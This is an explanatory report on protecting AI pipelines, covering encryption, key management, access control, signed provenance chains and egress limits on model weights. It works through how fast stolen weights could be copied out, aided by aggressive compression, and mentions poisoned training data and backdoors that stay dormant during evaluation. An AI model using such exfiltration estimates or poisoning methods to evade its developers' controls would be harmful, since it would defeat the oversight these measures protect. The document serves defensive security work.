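# Secure storage and trust infrastructure for AI development pipelines

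## What has to be protected in an AI pipeline

An AI pipeline is the series of steps by which an organisation turns data into a trained model and deploys it. Each step reads and writes files, called artifacts, such as datasets, programs, settings and copies of the model. Secure storage covers where artifacts are kept and who may open or change them. Trust infrastructure consists of the identities, keys, certificates, logs and hardware that let one party check another's claims about data, code or machines. Banks and hospitals need both for their records. An AI developer also has to protect its model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training, because anyone who obtains the weights and the code to run them has a working copy of the model.

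### One model, from collection to service

A company that builds a model to write software begins by collecting text and code from public web pages, licensed collections and perhaps its customers' own files. *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (Sherman, 2025), an issue brief from the Atlantic Council, a think tank, lists seven data components in such a project: training data, testing data, the model as a whole, its architecture (the layout through which data flows), its weights, and the connecting software, which comprises application programming interfaces (APIs) and software development kits. The training data can be enormous. Common Crawl, a free web archive, holds more than 250 billion pages.

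Data engineers need to read and write the raw collection, but labellers, who attach the right answer to each example, need only the batch they are working on. Theft of the collection exposes personal and licensed material. Altering it can do more lasting harm, because whoever controls the examples has some control over the rules the model learns from them. Keeping the data in a single location adds to both risks. Organisations often do this so that the training machines can fetch the data quickly, according to NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), guidance that New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre published jointly with agencies abroad.

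The company then runs its training code on a cluster of processors. It stores the code, the configuration (settings such as how fast the model learns) and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training and when it ends. Checkpoints let the company resume training after a crash, but each one is another file that a thief could take. Researchers need to start runs and read results, but few of them need to copy a finished checkpoint off the cluster.

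Post-training follows the main run and uses smaller, more carefully chosen sets of examples to shape how the model behaves. In *AI Integrity*, a policy report on tampering with AI systems, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) suspect that developers vet these sets less strictly than web data. Most of the examples come from private sources, so an attacker usually needs inside access. But an attacker with that access can study the company's filters and write examples that pass them.

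Next the team tests the model on questions it has not seen. Sherman notes that a start-up or a government agency may save its most realistic and sensitive examples for this purpose, so the test set can be worth stealing. Evaluators need the answers, but the team must keep them out of training, since a model that has trained on them can score well without the skill. Tampering with the test set can also hide other tampering, because organisations rely on tests to notice that a model has gone wrong. NCSC-NZ warns that a comparison means nothing if someone has also corrupted the reference data.

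For release, engineers package the weights with the files needed to load them. They deploy the package to the company's own servers or publish it on a model hub, a site such as Hugging Face where people share models and datasets. An altered package might contain weights that make the model misbehave, or ordinary malicious code that runs when somebody loads the file. Only the release engineers and their publishing program need write access to the package.

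Once a model is in service, the same weights sit on many machines at once. *CloakLM*, a 2026 paper on hiding weights in processor memory, describes training clusters as fairly uniform and tightly controlled, whereas serving spreads across rented processors, shared data centres and distant sites, with one checkpoint unchanged over millions of requests. Users send in prompts and documents, some of them confidential, and the company keeps logs. If the company also trains on user feedback, those inputs become training data. Outsiders could then, as Banerjee and Aarne describe, coax bad answers from the model and rate them highly.

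Every stage of the pipeline uses credentials, which are passwords, keys or tokens that prove to a system who or what is asking for access. Programs hold them as well as people, including the job that fetches data and the server that loads the weights. A storage system cannot distinguish a thief using a researcher's credential from the researcher. This is the reason for least privilege, the rule that each person or program gets only the access its task needs, and only for as long as it needs it.

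### Theft, tampering and outage

Security engineers sort these harms under three headings. Confidentiality means keeping information secret from people with no right to it. Integrity means keeping data and systems free from unauthorised change, and availability means keeping them running when people need them. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners used these terms in their earlier advice, *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024). Banerjee and Aarne think companies look after availability without prompting, because an outage immediately loses them revenue and customers. They believe confidentiality gets partial attention and integrity gets too little.

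Weights raise the first two concerns most sharply. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on one disk drive. That drive would hold the result of the whole research effort, which for closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A thief could run the copy without the original data or the training cluster, and the developer could not recall it. The same report warns that stolen weights would carry risks like those of openly published ones, potentially without any of the safeguards. It found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025.

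Integrity is harder to reason about because nobody can tell what a changed weight does by reading it, the way a programmer can with a changed line of code. Banerjee and Aarne argue that a change introduced through training data becomes part of what the model has learned and leaves no obvious trace. They consider crude edits to finished weights fairly easy to catch, because setting weights to zero leaves visible zeros and adding random noise raises the model's error, which developers routinely record at each checkpoint. They worry more about an attacker training a poisoned model elsewhere and substituting it for the real one. The substitute may behave normally in every test, but comparing its file with a fingerprint of the genuine file would still expose it, provided that someone took the fingerprint beforehand and kept it where the attacker could not reach it.

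Sherman argues that weights now receive too much attention. He recalls that around 2018 Washington treated the quantity of training data as the key to AI power. The debate has since shifted to weights, and he expects a fixation on any one component to produce lopsided policy. His objection is a fair warning about where to spend effort, because even though weights may be the main target, an attacker may well reach them through a stolen credential or a flaw in third-party software.

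### The basic tools

A control that protects data in one state may do nothing to protect it in another. A checkpoint is at rest when it is stored on a disk, in transit when it is moving from the training cluster to a server, and in use when a processor is calculating with it.

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the simplest form, the same key encrypts and decrypts. AES-256, the usual standard, uses 256-bit keys, so there are 2^256 (about 10^77) possible keys, far too many to try. A thief who steals an encrypted disk cannot read it without the key. Encryption therefore reduces the problem from guarding a large file to guarding a small key, though key management is a discipline in itself. Encryption works well for data at rest and in transit, but data in use is harder to protect because a processor ordinarily has to work on it unencrypted. One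 answer is a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine and from its operator.

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and changing any bit of the file changes the hash. With SHA-256, a common method, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. A two-terabyte checkpoint has a hash of the same length, 64 characters. Anyone who downloads a file can recompute its hash and compare it with the published one. But this check won't detect a replaced file if the attacker can also replace the published hash.

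Digital signatures close this gap with a pair of keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to everyone. Suppose a training team hands a checkpoint to a serving team. The training team's software hashes the file and uses the private key to turn that hash into a signature. The serving team hashes the file again and uses the public key to check whether the signature matches. If somebody has altered even one weight, it won't match, and nobody can make a new valid signature without the private key. Key pairs can also keep messages secret, because anybody can encrypt a message with the public key but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it.

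The serving team still has to know that the public key belongs to the training team. It can check this with a certificate, which states that a given key belongs to a given name and is signed by an authority both teams already trust. A web browser checks a certificate each time it opens a bank's site. The authority's own key is the root of trust, which is accepted without a further check.

Protecting data from tampering doesn't establish that it was good to begin with. NCSC-NZ cautions that hashes and signatures confirm that data matches what the source published, but cannot reveal changes made before publication. Sherman makes the same point about scraped web pages. Encryption and access rules can stop tampering after collection, but they don't fix pages that were already poisoned.

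### The joint guidance of May 2025

*AI Data Security*, released by the US National Security Agency (NSA) on 22 May 2025, is the fullest official statement of how these tools apply to AI data. The NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center wrote it with CISA, the Federal Bureau of Investigation and the national cyber security centres of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It builds on the 2024 guidance about deployment and is mainly for organisations that use AI in daily operations, including defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure.

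The agencies take their six lifecycle stages from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST): plan and design, collect and process data, build and use the model, verify and validate, deploy and use, operate and monitor. User feedback counts as new data, and they ask organisations to handle it as strictly as training data. Ten practices follow:

1. Use reliable sources and track provenance (where data came from and what anyone has done to it) in a signed ledger that accepts new entries but no edits.
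2. Check hashes to confirm that data has not changed in storage or on the way.
3. Sign original data and have whoever revises it sign the revision, with signature methods that resist quantum computers.
4. Process data on trusted infrastructure.
5. Classify data by sensitivity, set access to match, and generally give a system's output the same classification as its input.
6. Encrypt data at rest, in transit and during processing.
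7. Store data on certified devices.
8. Use privacy-preserving techniques, such as masking personal details or training on separate local datasets.
9. Erase drives securely before reuse or disposal.
10. Repeat risk assessments as threats change.

NSA and its partners recommend storing data on devices whose encryption components meet FIPS 140-3, a US government standard, at a security level each organisation chooses. The data goes into a signed database that is append-only where feasible, so each lasting edit, even cropping an image, becomes a new entry beside the old one. Before a training run, the team verifies the database's certificate. If the check fails, they advise aborting the run and auditing the whole database. They concede that old data may sometimes have to be removed, which is hard to reconcile with an append-only record.

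They use "trusted infrastructure" to mean a computing environment built on "zero trust", meaning that no user or machine gets access merely for being inside the network, with secure enclaves (called trusted execution environments above) for sensitive processing. They treat such arrangements as unfinished for data crawled from the open web. They advise organisations that cannot vet crawled data themselves not to use it until some form of trust infrastructure exists.

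The table lists the assets and threats at each of the six stages. Most of the controls come from the 2025 guidance. Banerjee and Aarne propose signed checkpoints, and the registry and the weights-only formats come from NCSC-NZ.

| Stage | Asset | Threat | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan and design | Access plan, choice of suppliers | An early choice that exposes later stages | Threat modelling, data classification |
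| Collect and process data | Raw data, labels | Theft of personal records, poisoned examples | Hash check at download, signature on arrival, provenance ledger |
| Build and use model | Code, checkpoints, credentials | Copied weights, swapped checkpoint | Access controls, encryption, signed checkpoints |
| Verify and validate | Test questions and answers | Answers leaking into training, altered reference data | Test data kept apart from training data, integrity checks |
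| Deploy and use | Released weights, loading code, API keys | Theft from a server, malicious code in the package | Registry of approved versions, weights-only file formats, secure enclaves |
| Operate and monitor | User inputs, feedback, logs | Leaked user data, poisoned feedback | Input and output monitoring, secure deletion |

Some of the agencies' advice is weaker than the rest. They suggest that slow change probably means data drift, in which a model becomes less accurate as the world changes, and that abrupt change more likely means an attack. But a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger, might cause neither kind of change. Banerjee and Aarne point out that backdoors can stay inactive during evaluation. The agencies also call filtering poisoned data out of web-scale collections a "best-effort endeavor" and prescribe no exact method.

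All of this guidance is advisory. In the press release, NSA (2025) "encouraged" organisations to adopt the practices, and the document comes "as is", without warranty. The document cites research on attacks but does not test whether the ten practices are effective, and it does not compare organisations that followed them with organisations that did not. This gap remained in March 2026, when NCSC-NZ wrote that the effectiveness of the growing range of AI security tools can be hard to verify.

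The evidence therefore has to come from several other kinds of source. Analysing a control's design shows what it guarantees if its assumptions hold. A laboratory attack can prove one of those assumptions false, but it doesn't show how often anyone exploits the flaw. To find out how many people sign their models or secure their servers, researchers have to measure public repositories and systems. Authorised break-ins test a whole organisation, including its staff, but usually one organisation at a time and on agreed terms. Incident reports and court records cover real losses and culprits, but they omit thefts that nobody noticed, so the lack of a confirmed theft of model weights is only weak reassurance.

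Experts try to cover that hidden part with threat analysis, which relies on their judgement. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and specialists, who ranked hardware protection for weights and other components while in use fourth among the most important areas of work, and a tamper-proof module for weights eighth. Three of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI laboratories, and the paper discloses that several of its recommendations could enlarge that market. Independent reviewers received the disclosure before they judged the work.

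## How encrypted storage and access control work

Encryption lets a company protect a large file by guarding a small key, so most of the work is storing keys and deciding who may use them. The case for the usual controls rests mainly on reasoning about their design, and it depends on engineers building them correctly.

### Two layers of keys

Large storage systems commonly use envelope encryption, in which one key encrypts the file and a second key encrypts the first. If a company instead encrypted all its checkpoints with one key and copied that key to every machine that needed them, any one of those machines could leak the key to everything, and replacing it would mean encrypting every file again.

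Suppose a training job has just finished a checkpoint of one terabyte. It saves the file in these steps:

1. The job asks the key management service, a program that looks after keys, for a data key. This is a random 256-bit number for this checkpoint alone.
2. The service checks the job's credential against a policy. If the policy allows the request, the service returns the data key in two forms, one plain and one encrypted under a master key.
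3. The job encrypts the checkpoint with the plain data key and writes the result to storage, with the encrypted data key beside it.
4. The job erases the plain data key from its memory.

The master key stays in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses a key without revealing it. When a server needs the checkpoint, it sends the encrypted data key to the key service. The service checks the policy again, logs the request, has the HSM decrypt the data key, and returns the decrypted key over an encrypted connection. The server then decrypts the checkpoint in its own memory. Because the HSM handles only the 32-byte data key, one module can protect a very large number of files.

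Someone who steals the disks gets an encrypted checkpoint and an encrypted data key, and can't use either without the master key. Storage systems usually run AES-256 in a mode that produces an authentication tag, a short value that depends on the data key and every byte of the checkpoint. If an intruder alters the stored checkpoint, the tag no longer matches and decryption fails. But anyone who holds the data key can make a new tag, so the tag doesn't replace a signature.

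The design is secure only if the data keys are truly random, the master key never leaves the HSM unencrypted, the machine that receives the unencrypted data key is free of intruders, and the policy lists the right requesters. A longer key doesn't help if an intruder is on that machine or the policy lists the wrong requesters.

Cooper and Schaffer (2019), in *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules*, set out four increasing levels of security under FIPS 140-3, the standard that NSA and its partners recommend. A summary by atsec (2019), a security testing company, shows how the requirements rise:

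| Level | Who may operate the module | Physical protection | Keys entered by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Separate roles | Production-grade parts | May be in plain form |
| 2 | Login by role or by person | Opaque casing that shows signs of tampering | May be in plain form |
| 3 | Login by person | Strong casing, with a response if someone opens a cover or door | Encrypted, sent over a trusted channel, or split between people |
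| 4 | Login with more than one factor | A full envelope that detects tampering, plus protection against extreme conditions and deliberately induced faults | As at level 3 |

The normal response to tampering is to erase the keys. NSA and its partners describe Level 3 as robust protection, but they use the definition from the older standard, FIPS 140-2. The difference between standards matters to federal buyers. According to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (CMVP) page, data under unvalidated encryption counts as unprotected, and the programme scheduled FIPS 140-2 modules to move to a historical list after 21 September 2026. Agencies may use modules on that list only in existing systems.

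A certificate covers only the module. Even a Level 4 HSM will decrypt a data key for any requester the policy allows, including an attacker with a stolen credential.

### Changing and destroying keys

Key rotation means replacing a key, either on a schedule or after a suspected leak. Envelope encryption allows operators to replace the master key without re-encrypting the checkpoints. The HSM decrypts each data key with the old master key and encrypts it with the new one. For 10,000 checkpoints of a terabyte each, the HSM processes 320 kilobytes of keys rather than 10 petabytes of weights.

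Rotation limits how long a stolen key stays useful, but many key services keep old versions of the master key so that old files remain readable. In that case, rotation protects only new files until somebody re-encrypts the old data keys. Rotation also doesn't stop a thief who already has a plain data key and a copy of the encrypted file. If the thief has the data key but hasn't yet copied the file, the company can still protect the checkpoint by re-encrypting all of it under a new data key.

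Encrypted data can also be deleted by destroying its key, which leaves the data in place but unreadable. This method, called cryptographic erase, is useful where overwriting is unreliable or impossible. Flash storage contains spare cells that the user cannot reach, and cloud customers have no direct access to the disks. The July 2025 draft of NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* notes that cryptographic erase typically takes a fraction of a second and may be the only viable way to purge data from cloud storage.

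The draft requires the owner to have encrypted the data before storing it, since turning encryption on later can leave older unencrypted copies on the device. The owner must also destroy every copy of the key, including any in backups or in escrow (held by a third party for emergencies). The final edition, published in September 2025, replaced one from 2014 (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025). It adds advice on when owners may rely on keys that someone else manages (NIST, 2025).

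An envelope system stores the encrypted data key beside the file and in every backup of it, so deleting one copy of the key leaves the others usable. Destroying the master key makes every copy useless, but it also makes every other file that depends on that master key unreadable. A company that expects to retire models one at a time should therefore give each model its own master key.

Separate keys also help with a problem that NSA and its partners left open, which is how to remove old data from an append-only record. If each entry has its own data key, and the master copy of that key is stored outside the record, the company can destroy the key to make the entry's content unreadable. The entry and its hash stay in place, so the record remains complete. Destroying the key does not remove what a model has already learned from the content.

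The speed of cryptographic erase is also a danger. An administrator who destroys a master key, by accident or out of malice, loses every checkpoint encrypted under it. Commercial key services commonly wait days or weeks before carrying out a request to destroy a key.

### Deciding who may decrypt

In role-based access control, administrators attach permissions to roles and assign people to those roles. An evaluator might be able to read test questions and query the candidate model, while a labeller can read and write one batch of examples. When an evaluator changes jobs, an administrator removes them from the role, which revokes the permissions it gave them. Roles are easy to audit as long as there aren't many of them. But 20 projects with five distinct roles each need 100 roles, and a busy administrator may settle for a few broad ones that give people more access than they need.

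Attribute-based access control replaces the list of roles with rules about the requester, the file and the circumstances. One rule might allow a person to read a dataset if they belong to the dataset's project, are using a company-managed computer and have clearance for the data's sensitivity class. That rule covers all 20 projects. But to find out who can read a given dataset, an auditor has to check the rule against every person. Anyone who can change a label can in effect grant access, so the labels need as much protection as the data.

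Programs need identities too. The old method was to put a password in a configuration file, where anyone who could read the file could copy it, and the password might work for years. A better method is for the system that launches a training job to confirm the job's identity to an identity service, which then issues a short-lived token. The token might expire after an hour and allow the job only to read one dataset and write to one folder. If it leaks into a log, it is useless by the next day. But an hour is long enough to copy 450 gigabytes over a one-gigabit connection, and an intruder who controls the job's machine can keep requesting new tokens until someone removes the intruder.

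In a zero-trust architecture, a gateway in front of each system intercepts every request and checks with a policy service whether that identity, on that device, may take that action at that time. An intruder who takes over a labeller's laptop can therefore reach the labeller's batch but not the checkpoints. The gateway can verify credentials and devices, but not the intentions of the person using them.

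Companies can limit the damage further by separating their environments. Training, testing and serving each get their own accounts, networks and master keys. The serving environment needs the released weights but not the raw training data, and nobody working in it needs to write to the training cluster. Only a release program can move a checkpoint from one environment to the next. The program is therefore an obvious target, so it should be small and few people should be able to change it.

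Some actions are dangerous enough to need two people. If an engineer asks to copy model weights out of the cluster, the system holds the request until a second authorised person approves it. The approval has to cover the exact file and destination, or the engineer could get approval for one copy and make a different one. The system must also prevent the engineer from creating a second account and using it to approve the request.

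A company can also use mathematics to enforce a two-person rule for a master key's backup. It treats the key as a number and draws a straight line with a random slope through that number on the vertical axis of a graph. Each custodian gets a different point on the line, away from the axis. Any two custodians can draw the line and read off the key, but one alone learns nothing, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any value. Real systems use modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock, because a point on an ordinary graph could reveal something about the key's likely size. Curves of higher degree let a company require three or more custodians. Two-person rules fail if the two people collude, or if the second approves everything without looking.

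The last group of controls protects the record of what happened. A versioned store keeps the old file when someone saves a new one under the same name. With a retention lock, even an administrator can't delete the old version before a set date. This helps a company recover from tampering or sabotage, although each retained checkpoint is another copy it has to protect.

Audit logs need similar protection, because an intruder with administrator rights will want to remove the evidence. The company can send log entries to a separate account that the training cluster's administrators cannot change. It can also chain the entries together by giving each entry eₙ a hash hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ), computed from the previous hash and the new entry. If someone edits entry 500, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. An auditor who saved the latest hash before the edit can then detect the change. The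 chain can't reveal events that the intruder kept out of the log, and the log is of little use unless someone reviews it.

### Limits on outgoing traffic

Unlike all these controls, a limit on outgoing traffic doesn't depend on identifying the requester correctly. A thief with every permission still has to move the weights out of the network, and they are far larger than most data worth stealing. *Prevent data exfiltration*, a post on AWS's security blog, notes that teams concentrate on incoming traffic and often leave outgoing traffic unrestricted to avoid breaking applications.

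A theft takes time T = S / (n × r), where S is the number of bits to send, n is the number of exits from the network and r is the rate at each exit. A trillion weights at 8 bits each come to 8 × 10¹² bits, or one terabyte. Sending them through one exit at 1 gigabit per second (10⁹ bits) takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. Limiting the rate to 1 megabit per second (10⁶ bits) increases this to 8 million seconds, or about 93 days.

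Changing the assumptions changes the result a great deal:

| Case | Data to send | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion weights at 8 bits | 1 TB | 2.2 hours | 93 days |
| The same weights at 4 bits | 500 GB | 1.1 hours | 46 days |
| Compressed to 1 bit per weight | 125 GB | 17 minutes | 12 days |
| Compressed to 0.16 bits per weight | 20 GB | 2.7 minutes | 1.9 days |
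| 8 bits, ten exits at the stated rate | 1 TB | 13 minutes | 9.3 days |
| 100 billion weights at 8 bits | 100 GB | 13 minutes | 9.3 days |

The two rows for strong compression correspond to the range of 16 to 100 times that *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports. The paper measures compression against 16-bit weights, so its factor of 16 shrinks the 8-bit file in the table only eightfold. Its compression is higher than normal because a thief doesn't need to run the model in compressed form, and can unpack it later and repair the damage with further training.

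The evidence is better for the lower end than for the upper end. Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 1.5 billion weights to 1.15 bits per weight, and after repair training its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. A model with 7 billion weights dropped from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits, although it received only a twentieth as much repair training. For compression beyond 100 times, they rely on a 70-billion-weight model whose compressed weights stayed numerically close to the originals, but they didn't run full evaluations of it. A careful defender should plan for the 12-day row and regard the 1.9-day row as possible.

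Traffic limits have to be combined with monitoring, because delaying a theft only helps if somebody notices it in the meantime. If the defender has a fixed chance p of noticing each day, a theft lasting T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)ᵀ. With a 5% daily chance, a 93-day theft succeeds less than 1% of the time, but a 12-day theft succeeds about 55% of the time. Brown and colleagues assume a daily chance of just 0.1%, because they expect a patient intruder to keep activity low, and even the 93-day theft then succeeds about 90% of the time. They acknowledge that heavier traffic would make detection more likely, which their model leaves out.

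A popular service also needs more than one megabit per second. An informal estimate in the discussion of *text compression can help secure model weights*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts OpenAI's text output at about a terabyte a day, roughly the size of a frontier model. That averages 93 megabits per second, so capping output at its normal level would delay a thief by about one day. One commenter replied that the thief would have to displace all customer traffic for those 24 hours, which someone would surely notice. A thief who could use a tenth of the traffic unnoticed would need ten days.

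Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 essay by Ryan Greenblatt, argues for capping the total amount of data that leaves, as well as how fast it leaves. A developer training for capability alone would use about 20 tokens (pieces of words) per weight. Greenblatt expects the developer's best model to generate at most ten to a hundred times as many tokens as it trained on, and perhaps notably fewer, because heavier use would justify training a better model. The model's total lifetime output might then be no more than a few orders of magnitude larger than its weights. If the developer could shrink that output enough, even a thief who controlled every outgoing message would reach the cap before copying all the weights.

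Greenblatt proposes using two data centres. The inner one holds the valuable model, the outer one serves customers, and both hold a weaker model whose theft the developer could tolerate. The weaker model predicts each of the valuable model's replies, and the inner centre sends only the information needed to correct those predictions. Greenblatt, who claims no expertise in security, gives a 25% chance that such a scheme could cheaply force thieves to break in physically and a 60% chance that it would at least be a useful line of defence.

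Later work has made the compression part more credible. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), by Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, reports shrinking replies to about 3% of their original size by first having the model rewrite them more briefly. Applied to a terabyte of replies a day, that would leave 30 gigabytes. A thief would then need about four days to send out a 125-gigabyte compressed model using all the traffic, or six weeks using a tenth of it. Better compression helps both the defender and the thief, and the delay depends on the ratio of the compressed model's size to the compressed daily traffic.

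Their most extreme method sends just ten yes-or-no answers from a large model to a small one, which then revises its own reply. On several tests, the small model improved nearly as much, or more, when it answered its own questions, which suggests that much of the gain comes from reconsidering the reply. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports that Anthropic's security measures now include traffic limits.

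A limit also has to cover every route out, including backups, software updates, error reports and remote logins, because ten overlooked connections would cancel out a tenfold reduction in speed. Greenblatt proposes running all cables through a single entrance, where several independent devices count the data, and searching people as they leave, since they could carry out a drive without using the network. The company will sometimes need to move a checkpoint to another data centre and can't wait 93 days, so it needs a separate, faster route for approved transfers, where the two-person rule would fit naturally.

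### When the thief's account may decrypt

Encrypted storage protects data on stolen or discarded drives and keeps it from a prying storage provider. The main objection to it is that it doesn't stop someone using an account that is allowed to decrypt, so a thief using a researcher's account can get the data key as easily as the researcher can. Training jobs also need permission to decrypt, because they have to read the latest checkpoint after a crash. A company that withdrew this permission from its researchers and training jobs would halt its own research.

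RAND (2024), a US research organisation that interviewed 32 experts on protecting weights, argues that most researchers don't need the weights file itself. Few uses require people to be able to read all the weights, so a company can give them a narrow interface that resists copying instead. An evaluator needs the model's answers, and a service that holds the weights can accept questions and return text. Someone adapting the model can submit examples and settings, and receive the name of a new checkpoint that never leaves the cluster. Only a handful of programs then need permission to decrypt the weights, and engineers can examine those programs closely.

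This works only while the interface stays narrow. A researcher who can run any code on a machine that holds the weights has raw access to them in practice, and developing a better training method often requires changing the code that runs there. The company can require a second person to review such changes, and some key services release keys to a machine only after verifying what software it is running. Both measures add a step before a researcher can test an idea.

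Greenblatt's essay suggests giving researchers more freedom on servers next to the main data centre, while capping how much data could leave those servers. Graphs and test scores would fit easily under the cap, but a checkpoint would be too large. Researchers could still log in from elsewhere, but everything sent to their screens would count towards the cap.

Giving fewer people access lowers the chance that an account able to decrypt the data is compromised. Suppose each of these accounts has a 1% chance of being compromised in a year, independently of the others. With 200 accounts, the chance of losing at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. With 20 accounts, it is 18%.

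Thiergart (2025) warned in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, that the strict compartments typical of secret government programmes would impose "prohibitive productivity costs" on AI companies. Thiergart co-leads an industry task force on the highest level of protection for weights, so the warning doesn't come from an opponent of security, but the talk gives no figures for the lost productivity. Thiergart also said that some developers' weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, where limiting the data centre's traffic has no effect.

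The staff time a security control takes up depends on how often people trigger it. If researchers start 500 jobs a day and a colleague spends ten minutes checking each, the checks take 83 hours a day, or full-time work for about ten people. If the company exports weights twice a week, the same check takes 20 minutes a week. Changes to the code that runs beside the weights fall between these in frequency, and they are the hardest to limit because researchers make them all the time and a harmful one can expose the whole model.

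## How a chain of trust links data to a deployed model

A chain of trust lets a serving team verify that the training job produced the checkpoint it received, and that the job used the dataset the data team approved. The chain is a series of hashes and signatures, each covering the result of the step before it. Access controls limit who can change a file, but they don't let the next team confirm that nobody did.

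### From four shards to a signed model

Suppose the data team stores its training set as four files, or shards, called S₁ to S₄. If the team hashed the whole set in one pass, a mismatch would show that something had changed but not where. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, also shows where. The team hashes each shard, then hashes the results in pairs until a single hash, the root R, remains:

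- Shards: h₁ = H(S₁), h₂ = H(S₂), h₃ = H(S₃), h₄ = H(S₄)
- Pairs: h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂), h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄)
- Root: R = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)

Someone then changes one word in S₃. This changes h₃, and therefore h₃₄ and R, while h₁, h₂, h₄ and h₁₂ stay the same. An auditor who kept the original tree builds a new one from the current shards and compares the two from the root down. The roots differ, so something has changed. The two values of h₁₂ match, so the first two shards are unchanged. The values of h₃₄ differ, and of the two hashes below it only h₃ has changed, so the altered shard is S₃. With about a million shards, the auditor would have to go down only 20 levels.

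The tree also gives short proofs. To show that S₃ belongs to the dataset with root R, the data team provides S₃, h₄ and h₁₂, and the checker recomputes h₃, h₃₄ and R. For a million shards, the proof needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. Real systems mark shard hashes and pair hashes differently, so nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as a shard.

An intruder who can change a shard may be able to rebuild the tree as well, so the root needs a signature. The whole chain then runs as follows:

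1. The data team signs R.
2. Before training, the job checks that signature and recomputes R from the shards it is about to read. If the roots differ, it stops.
3. When training ends, the job writes a provenance statement, a signed claim about what went in and what came out. It contains R, the hashes of the training code and settings, and the hash W of the finished weights.
4. The release program checks the statement, confirms that R and the code are on an approved list, and signs the package of weights and supporting files.
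5. The server that will run the model checks the release signature, hashes the files again, and loads them only if every hash matches.

The altered S₃ fails at step 2. If someone swaps the checkpoint after training, the replacement's hash doesn't equal W, so the release program rejects it at step 4. A checkpoint swapped on the server fails at step 5. But if someone alters S₃ before the data team first computes R, every check passes.

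*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing a model as early as possible and checking the signature just before the model is loaded into memory. It advises signing both when training ends and when the model is published, because an insider could tamper with the file in between.

### Tying a key to a name

The server in step 5 must confirm that the public key it uses belongs to the release program. Traditionally, the company creates a key pair, proves its identity to a certificate authority and receives a certificate that lasts a year or more. It signs every release with the private key, which it keeps in an HSM. This works well inside one company, which can run its own authority and install the authority's root key on every server.

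It works less well among strangers, because publishers must guard a key for years, and users must find the right public key and learn when the publisher withdraws it. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025), a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, gives two examples. Earlier studies found that publishers of fewer than 2% of the models on Hugging Face used its signing feature, which requires them to manage their own keys. The Python Package Index, the main source of Python software, dropped a similar option in 2023 because few publishers used it and users could not verify a significant portion of the signatures.

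Sigstore, an open-source project, removes the long-lived key. People call its method "keyless", although it does use a key for a short time:

1. The signer's software creates a new key pair.
2. The signer logs in through an existing account. A training job can present its own identity token instead.
3. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, checks the login and issues a certificate that ties the new public key to that identity. The certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model.
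4. The software signs the model's hash, sends the signature and certificate to a public transparency log called Rekor, and discards the private key.
5. The publisher uploads the model together with the certificate, the signature and the log's proof that it holds the entry.

A user can check the model years later, after the certificate has expired, because the log shows that the model was signed while the certificate was valid.

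The log is also a Merkle tree, with entries in place of shards. Its operator signs the root at intervals and can prove that today's tree contains all of yesterday's. Anyone who kept yesterday's root can therefore detect a deleted or edited entry. The chained audit log described earlier offers the same protection, but an auditor has to recompute every hash after an old entry to tie it to the latest hash. In a Merkle tree with a billion entries, the same check takes about 30 hashes.

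The idea comes from Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that engineers set up after hackers broke into the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar in 2011. Website owners can search these logs for certificates they never requested. As Meiklejohn and colleagues explain, such a log lets the owner discover a bad certificate but doesn't prevent one from being issued. Likewise, an insider who can use a company's signing identity can still sign a model, and the company will notice only if somebody watches the log. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* therefore goes too far in claiming that logging stops a rogue insider from releasing models under the company's name.

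| | Long-lived key and certificate | Sigstore |
|---|---|---|
| The signer must protect | A private key, for years | A login account or the identity of a training job |
| The user must know | The authority's root key | The expected identity, its login provider and Sigstore's root keys |
| A thief can | Sign anything until users learn of the theft | Sign while the access lasts, leaving a public entry each time |
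| Main drawback | Storing, replacing and withdrawing keys | Dependence on outside services, and a public record of who signed and when |

A company that doesn't want to publish its signing times can run a private copy of Sigstore, though outsiders then can't watch the log.

### A signature format for models

A released model is usually a folder containing the weights, settings, a tokenizer (which splits text into pieces for the model), and often several versions of the same weights for different software. If the publisher signed each file separately, a user would have to collect and check many signatures, and an attacker could mix validly signed files from different releases.

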